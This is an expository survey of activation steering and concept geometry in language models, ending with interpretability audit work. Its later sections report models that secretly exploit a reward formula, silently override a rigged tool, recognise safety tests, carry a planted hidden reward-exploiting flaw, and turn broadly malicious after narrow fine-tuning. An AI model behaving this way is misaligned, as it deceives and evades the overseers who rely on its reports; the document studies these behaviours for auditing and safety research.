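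Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula at some strengths and predicted the results at others. The predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98, and the predicted tipping points with the real ones at 0.97. The 0.98 is weaker support for a straight line than it appears, because many smooth curves that rise from near 0 to near 1 would also give a high correlation. The correlation for tipping points is better evidence because it tests whether steering and examples combine as the formula requires.

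This is real evidence of linear behaviour, because the researchers added the vectors before the final layer, where a linear effect isn't guaranteed. But the pattern held only between strengths of −3 and 3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and in another model, Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. The formula also fits averages over many questions better than individual answers, so it could fit well even if the vector had the opposite effect on some prompts.

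These findings don't conflict with Hewitt's, because Bigelow and colleagues measured only the choice between "yes" and "no" and would not have detected unrelated changes caused by a stronger vector. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, the effect of steering varied systematically with the vector's length, but steering for sadness also changed the model's degree of belief that anger was present.

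### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its length and its direction. Take the activation (0, 3) and a concept direction (1, 0). Adding $\alpha = 4$ units of the concept gives (4, 3), which has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the concept direction. Adding 8 units gives (8, 3), with a length of about 8.5 and a cosine of 0.94, so doubling $\alpha$ here raises the cosine only slightly. For the longer activation (0, 30), adding 4 units gives a cosine of only 0.13, because the same $\alpha$ turns a longer activation less towards the concept.

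Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied changes in direction and length separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on the original activations, on copies rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Probes trained on the rescaled copies worked about as well as those trained on the originals, while probes trained on the lengths alone were close to chance.

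This result is consistent with the idea that scaling a concept's vector scales the concept's intensity, because that idea concerns the vector one concept contributes, not the whole activation. If the rest of the activation stays the same, lengthening that vector also brings the activation closer to the concept's direction. The result suggests, though, that the vector's length relative to the rest of the activation matters more than its absolute length.

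Some researchers therefore steer by rotating activations instead of adding to them. To reach a cosine of 0.8 in the example, they would change (0, 3) to (2.4, 1.8), which points the same way as (4, 3) but keeps its length of 3. Aparin and Gaintseva found that keeping the length fixed during a large rotation can badly damage the model's predictions. At a target cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer gave the best predictions in every test, with little change in the target behaviour. Since 20% was the largest increase they tried, the best value may be higher.

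They suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for other information about the text. Another possibility is that later layers add vectors of roughly their usual size, which change the direction of a longer activation less. Either way, describing the strength of steering takes more than one number. Hewitt's four strengths also differ in both angle and length, so repeating the first experiment with the overall length held fixed would show whether the angle alone is enough to switch tasks.

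### Steering for several things at once

Adding two vectors can have a weaker effect than expected even when their effects are linear. Suppose a formality vector raises formality by 1 but lowers warmth by 0.5, and a warmth vector raises warmth by 1 but lowers formality by 0.5. Their sum raises each by only 0.5. Doubling both vectors would raise each by the intended 1. With more concepts, a researcher could measure all the side effects and solve for the right strengths. If the effects are non-linear, the effect of the sum is not the sum of the separate effects, so strengths calculated in this way would fail.

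The evidence that adding directions adds their meanings is mixed. Edits to several squares at once worked in OthelloGPT, though only after a search over strengths, and researchers have steered chat models towards several formatting instructions at once. Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), who had difficulty steering reliably for multiple concepts and proposed improvements. Such difficulties are weak evidence against additivity unless someone has also measured the side effects of each vector alone.

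Some goals may require a combination of directions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models while they answered questionnaires about taking risks or performed tasks that involved risk. The directions that changed what the models reported were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore leave its decisions almost as risky as before.

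Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that one steering vector succeeds on some prompts and fails on others because concepts overlap. They assume that each concept has a fixed direction, but not that the directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. For each prompt they compute an axis, which is the difference between the activations with and without an instruction to express the concept. The part of a steering vector along this axis moves the output steadily towards the concept. The part perpendicular to the axis helps if it contains more of the target concept than of all the others, and hinders otherwise. The axis and the perpendicular directions around it form the cylinder that gives the hypothesis its name.

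On this account, nobody can tell from the axis which perpendicular directions will help. This is because when there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis, as in the earlier example of cat, happy and rain.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the perpendicular part of a steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the output also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. This fits the theory, but shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector, which would have both effects on almost any theory. In one layer of Gemma-2B, they also found that prompts with similar axes did not start to express the concept at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.03). The theory predicts this, but non-linear processing in the later layers would also produce it. The theory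 also gives each concept one fixed direction, so it doesn't explain how later layers could switch a task off as its vector gets longer.

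## Which concepts are not single directions?

Some concepts have many values whose order doesn't fit on a straight line. The days of the week repeat, so Sunday should be as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Researchers have found circles, helices and other curves for such concepts in language models, and a more unusual encoding in small recurrent networks. They disagree about how much of the linear representation hypothesis these findings refute.

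### Seven days on a circle

If the seven days are evenly spaced in order on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51° apart, and Monday and Thursday are about 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is cos(77°), or about 0.22, from the centre of the circle, where there is no day. The shorter arc between them passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Two linear probes can still identify the day exactly by recovering its two coordinates. One probe is enough to detect a particular day. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

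Steering is harder because no single direction moves every day to the next, even though each day has its own direction. The vector that turns Monday into Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at 154°, gives a point at 136°, which is back towards Wednesday rather than on towards Friday.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles like this in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the entries of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and looked for groups whose activity is *irreducible*. A two-dimensional representation is reducible if it splits into two independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle does neither, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays,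 months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on their measure of irreducibility. They found few other interpretable shapes, and don't know whether such shapes are rare or the method misses them.

To test whether these circles affect the models' answers, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama answered 29, and both did much better on months. At the token that names the day, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate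 with it.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted combination of

$$a,\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

The first term is a line, and a number's position on it depends on the number's size. The others are circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. For example, 27 and 37 have the same positions on the first three circles but different positions on the fourth and on the line. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

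Circles are useful for addition because numbers can be added by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. These angles add to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers this way.

Their main test used GPT-J. They gave it one sum, replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activation for the other number. The nine largest principal components of the real activation gave 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not have this effect. But the helix did worse than the principal components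 on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably leaves out part of how the model represents numbers.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition, rather than by a similar rotation around a circle of twelve. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, then converts 14 to February. When they copied part of the layer-18 activation from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

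Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the token that names the month. At the last token, where the model does the addition, a circle appears only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has combined the two inputs. This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, who intervened at the token that names the day. The circle there represents which day the question is about, but the model doesn't have to rotate it to get the answer. Anyone who inferred the calculation from the circle's shape would have been wrong.

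### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle drawn through the days of the week includes every point between them, but a model might use only the seven points for the days themselves. Engels and colleagues found a hint that the points in between also have meaning. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday.

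Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found it was small. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while the days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved the activation about as far. They then asked the model to predict when a train leaves. Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large change along an early–late direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Time of day therefore seems to have a fairly ordinary direction of its own.

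For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most activations moved towards the centre but stayed at the angle of one of the two days, so the gaps between days don't represent uncertainty about the day either. When neither day was more likely, activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. This fits Olah's second tenet, that intensity is represented by scaling.

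Gupta and colleagues also moved the layer 2 activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, and weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result may not apply to a continuous concept like colour.

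### Counting the characters in a line

A real curve is more likely in the representation of a quantity with many values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to compute how many characters the line already contains, although it receives only tokens.

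This count does not have a single direction, even though a linear probe after the first layer predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The probe succeeds because one projection of the curve rises fairly steadily with the count.

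Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the counts lie on a curve. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need vectors of very different lengths, and the model's normalisation steps remove most differences in length. A curve can keep the vectors about equally long and still separate neighbouring counts.

The second reason is that attention compares vectors using dot products. If the model stored the current count and the line width as single numbers, their dot product would be the ordinary product of the two, which keeps rising with the count instead of peaking when the count reaches the line width. If both are stored as points on a circle of radius 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it peaks when they match. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the count until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width,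 so these heads respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

The causal evidence is good. Removing the subspace that contains the curve worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

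Other quantities also lie on curves. Gurnee and colleagues cite *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) for similar shapes for colours, dates and years. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

Even a curve can be too simple a description of a concept. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports experiments that trained a model to place its character counts on an idealised helix. Its line breaks were wrong by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 8.4 when the target was an evenly spaced line and 4.6 when the model was trained directly on line breaking. The helix was a slightly better target than the line, but neither captured everything that helps with the task.

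### A code that depends on length

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation that is harder to reconcile with linear methods. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks represented each token by a direction and its position in the sequence by the length of the vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

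For example, suppose A has the direction (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), and the network adds the first token at strength 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes (1.01, 0.1). To read it, the network finds the largest coordinate, outputs A and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the next token is B. Ignoring the third token, the first coordinate is 0.1 or 1.1 when the second token is A, and 0 or 1 when it is B, so no threshold can directly separate the two cases.

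Csordás and colleagues tested three kinds of edit meant to make the network repeat a sequence with some of its tokens changed. Two rely on the sequence being stored linearly, one with a separate subspace for each position and the other with a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often each edit worked.

| Length of the running vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion code |
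|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also works on the large networks, where the linear edits work even better, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses the onion code. The evidence that the small networks use it also depends on the linear edits failing there. The search method probably didn't cause that failure, because it found linear subspaces in equally small networks trained without feeding their own output back in.

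Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models could develop codes similar to the onion code, because they also have to fit many features into a limited space. But they tested only recurrent networks on one simple task. The onion code is also poorly suited to general storage, because the network has to read the items in order.

### What do these shapes refute?

Engels and colleagues titled an early version of their paper "Not all language model features are linear". After a debate about what "linear" meant, they changed the word to "one-dimensionally linear". They now describe the circles as linear in that each lies in a small flat subspace, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the helix a non-linear manifold and count it as evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis.

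Much of this disagreement is about words. The circles and helices contradict "one concept, one direction" but not the idea that a model combines concepts by adding vectors. Researchers can monitor such a quantity with several linear probes instead of one. Changing it is harder because the right vector to add depends on the current value, as it did for "the next day".

The onion code conflicts with more of the linear representation hypothesis. In the example, the activation is still a sum of fixed vectors, so it meets Garg and colleagues' definition of linear representation. But "A in first place" and "A in second place" have parallel vectors, (1, 0) and (0.1, 0), so no linear probe can respond to one and ignore the other. The code also breaks Olah's second tenet, because the vector's length represents A's position rather than its strength. Hewitt's vector with four strengths shows that a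 transformer can respond to length in a similar way, but not that any transformer stores information this way on its own.

### Steering along a curve

If the values of a concept lie on a curve, it makes sense to steer along the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each value, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and replaced the model's activation with points along the curve between two averages. For comparison, they also used points on the straight line between the same two averages.

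Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the likely answers. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without steering.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
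|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve lowered the scores by a factor of 2.8 on average, and lower is better. The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For all four concepts, the activations they found followed the curve more closely than the straight line did.

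But both paths start and end at the same points, so the gain is limited to intermediate values and doesn't help someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday. The smoothness also depends on the layer. With the same kind of curve and the same prompts, Gupta and colleagues got a smooth change at layer 28, close to the output, but a stepwise one at layer 2.

Straight steering can fail more seriously for continuous quantities. In an experiment in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model predicts numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and the aim is to move the mean to 500. Straight steering achieves this but makes the predicted spread much too wide, a side effect that checking only the mean would have missed. Steering along the curve of the model's representations keeps the spread close to 100.

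These methods need labelled examples and a known order, which a researcher has for weekdays but perhaps not for sycophancy. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns the shape of the activations without labelled averages or a prescribed order. The method reached the target value on all four arithmetic tasks tested, but it produced more natural paths than other methods only on the tasks with fewer possible answers.

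### Does curvature matter for safety?

Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several traits more relevant to safety in two small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. Their method maps activations into a space whose coordinates include products of the original ones. It computes the difference in means in that space, adds it to the mapped activation, and converts the result back, so a straight step in the new space becomes a curved one in the original.

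The first four rows of the table show the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that fits the trait. The last four show the rise in the rating out of 100 that another language model gave to free text. A "corrigible" model is willing to let people correct or change it.

| Trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
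| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curved steering outperformed straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but in only three of the eight free-text ones, with one tie. The gains in Phi are hard to interpret because straight steering barely worked there, moving the answers by less than 3 points. A poorly chosen layer or steering strength could produce the same gap even if the representation had no curvature.

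Raval and colleagues explain the gains partly by showing that different groups of prompts need different steering directions, which their method supplies automatically. Choosing between several straight vectors depending on the prompt could also do this, so it doesn't require a curve. Their main example is corrigibility in Llama, the only multiple-choice comparison in which straight steering did better, so adapting to the prompt isn't always enough to beat straight steering.

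The usual data for safety concepts cannot reveal a curve, because researchers typically compare two groups, such as honest and deceptive answers, and two averages always lie on a straight line. A better test would grade examples by degree, such as from harmless requests to very dangerous ones, and check whether the averages lie on a curve. If they do, a steering vector fitted to the two extremes could have odd effects on requests in the middle, which include many of the difficult ones.

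## Can concept directions help shape and audit a model?

Training can change a model's character in ways its developers didn't intend, so someone has to check for such changes before release. Researchers use concept directions to limit these changes and to look for their causes. These methods should be judged against simpler ones, such as searching the training data or asking the model.

### Turning a character trait into a direction

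In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, which are concept directions for character traits such as sycophancy. A language model turns a plain-English description of the trait into instructions to show the trait, instructions to show its opposite, and questions that should bring out the difference. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of answers (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

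Subtracting the vector while the model runs should weaken the trait. The textbook also describes later work that built ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality trait, and combined them by addition. Hewitt's results are a reason to test such sums before relying on them.

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to study fine-tuning in chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how far fine-tuning shifted a model's average activation along each vector. For example, a move from 1.0 to 1.8 along the sycophancy vector would be a shift of 0.8. These shifts correlated strongly with changes in the models' behaviour. To predict a shift before training, the team compared the answers in the training data with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers lie further along the vector, training on them should move the model in that direction.

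Their method limits the shift by adding a vector for the unwanted trait during training. Suppose fitting the training examples takes 2 units of sycophancy and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model produces the 2 units itself. If the researchers add 2 units during training, the model already fits the examples, so there is little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. When they remove the vector afterwards, the model is back at 0. Adding 3 units would instead train the model to produce −1, leaving it less sycophantic than the original once the vector is removed.

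This cancellation is exact only if the vector captures everything the model learns about the trait from the examples. Chen and colleagues found that steering during training preserved the models' general abilities better than subtracting the vector after training.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends the idea from single traits to a chat model's whole default character, the helpful assistant. It links this character to one direction, which seems to encode properties of the assistant and of the character types it draws on. Users can deliberately prompt a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and the model can also drift away during some ordinary conversations.

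A developer could watch for this drift or limit it, but how much either helps depends on how good the assistant character is. If training has made the assistant flatter users, keeping the model at the assistant end of the axis will keep it flattering them.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies from 2025 with results of this kind. It also cites work in which the training data looked harmless, such as individually innocuous biographical facts.

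One explanation is that the model already has a direction for malicious or toxic characters. Moving along it makes every harmful training example more probable at once, and gradient descent may learn this shift more easily than a rule that applies only to code. The shift also makes the model more malicious in all other contexts.

Two studies from 2025 support this. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the activity of sparse autoencoder entries before and after harmful fine-tuning and found an entry for toxic characters that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from one misaligned version of Qwen 2.5 14B. Removing that direction also reduced misbehaviour in versions fine-tuned on different datasets. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which fits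 the same explanation.

The direction therefore transfers between datasets, at least among versions of one model. It is unlikely to transfer unchanged between models trained separately, because their activations use different coordinates and may have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers can compute a new direction for each model, but that shows only that the method transfers. The removal test also does not establish what the direction represents. A direction for harmful content in general would probably pass the test, and removing it might make the model worse at recognising harm.

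### Putting activations into words

All these methods need a trait to look for, but an auditor often starts with a strange transcript and no hypothesis. The model's written reasoning may not help. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools that inspect activations directly.

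One such tool is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English. It starts as two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation $h$. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction $\hat h$ accurate, which the researchers measure as

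$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1.

The researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of text, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. Without the summaries, some runs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving, because the reward doesn't require readable English. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

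An NLA doesn't require concepts to be directions. A verbaliser could in principle infer the colour of a disc in OthelloGPT from the directions for its owner and the player to move, which a linear probe can't do. But it might then report a colour that the model had never computed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider such extra inference a serious worry. NLAs also lose any information stored only in an activation's length, because the researchers rescale every activation to length 1.

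The descriptions also contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, a verbaliser named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Readers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model suspects in the same way.

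### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian to an English prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the mention of vodka. The model seemed to represent the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language.

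In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method based on sparse autoencoders confirmed this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

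Although NLAs don't need directions, the researchers used steering vectors to test them. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model used. However, the setting was fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the result did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

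### Does the model suspect a test?

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Researchers usually look for signs of this in the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model grade the NLA descriptions at those tokens. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

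By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. On a well-known test in which the model can blackmail an engineer, NLAs detected less awareness than the written reasoning showed, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to 50 ordinary coding sessions and flagged 2 of them, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a flagged rate just above 5% is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The label is also broad, because a description that names a coding benchmark counts as awareness, although a model might recognise the format of a task without concluding that it is being watched.

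Two further experiments support the measure. In the first, adding a steering vector for "this is a test" raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. The method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers added the vector to the same activations that the NLA then described. The second experiment avoids this problem by rewriting the prompts to look more realistic. Awareness was equal or lower on all eleven rewritten evaluations, but several differences were small enough to be noise. The evidence supports comparisons between evaluations better than any particular percentage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a linear probe might also detect unspoken awareness, and probes need much less compute.

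### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help an auditor reach the right conclusion, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted flaw. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chat model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the root cause of the behaviour.

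The agent could succeed without seeing any training data, using only an NLA and the ability to talk to the model. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

With only plain text search of the pretraining data, the agent found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs are therefore most useful to an auditor who doesn't have the data or doesn't know what to search for. The choice of layer also mattered, since the text from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the root cause.

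The verbaliser in this test began as a copy of the flawed model, so its own weights contained traces of the fictional study. Its description of the study may have come from those weights instead of the activations. This hardly matters for the audit, because the description identifies the cause either way. It would matter if someone used the description as evidence of what the model was representing at a particular moment.

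An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens and the workspace

The *Jacobian lens*, another 2026 method from Anthropic, depends much more on linearity. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final activation changes when each coordinate at an earlier layer changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues used the same kind of derivative to get their linear maps for facts. Leaving out normalisation, the lens estimates the score of a token $y$ from an earlier activation $h$ as

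$$\gamma(y)\cdot Jh=(J^{\top}\gamma(y))\cdot h,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's unembedding vector. The vector $J^{\top}\gamma(y)$ is therefore a linear probe for that word, and it needs no labelled examples.

For example, suppose "king" has the unembedding vector (1, 0), "queen" has (0, 1), and the later layers swap the two coordinates. Comparing a middle-layer activation of (3, 1) directly with the unembedding vectors suggests "king". Applying the Jacobian first gives (1, 3), which correctly favours "queen".

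Anthropic's researchers use the lens to study what they call a *workspace*, named after a theory in neuroscience. It is a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts a model is reasoning with. They report that once "France" appears in Claude's workspace, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When they blocked the workspace, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. Grammar and the recall of simple facts hardly depend on the workspace.

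This makes the workspace a sensible place to look for a model's plans, but it is poorly suited to finding habits. If a model flatters users automatically, the words for flattery may never appear there. The lens also has only one probe per token, so it can only show an idea like "exploiting a reward model" as several separate words.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, distinguishes the model's actual workspace from the "J-space", the sparse sums of the lens's vectors that researchers use to approximate it. The approximation assumes that the vectors used to read words from an activation are also the parts that make it up, although a concept's probe vector and its representation vector can differ.

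### Writing text to match a direction

A direction found by one of these methods still needs an interpretation. Researchers usually search a large collection of text for passages that activate it, but the collection may contain no good example. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write the examples instead. Given a direction $v$, the trained model generates a text, which the researchers run through the original model. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between $v$ and the activations at the text's last 16 tokens. Anyone can check the result by running the text again, which isn't possible for an NLA's description.

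They trained one such model, starting from Qwen3.6-27B, and gave it activations from text it had not seen. The model's first attempt at a matching text had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the target, measured after subtracting the average activation. The best of 64 attempts reached 0.87, while the best match from a search of 10 million tokens of web text reached 0.60. Tigges and colleagues similarly report that text written from a description of a single neuron could activate it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

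De Schamphelaere and colleagues then tested whether a language model could identify a steering vector's concept from the texts. They gave the model each method's output and had it pick the concept from ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The first column of results covers difference-in-means vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench, and the second covers vectors trained by gradient descent for 119 behaviours.

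| What the judge saw | Difference in means | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Text written to match the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Ordinary output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Summary of the Jacobian lens's top ten words | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Passages found by searching a corpus | 61.4% | 51.3% |

For the trained vectors, steering the model and reading its output worked as well as either of the new tools. Picking from ten options is also easier than an auditor's task of naming an unknown concept.

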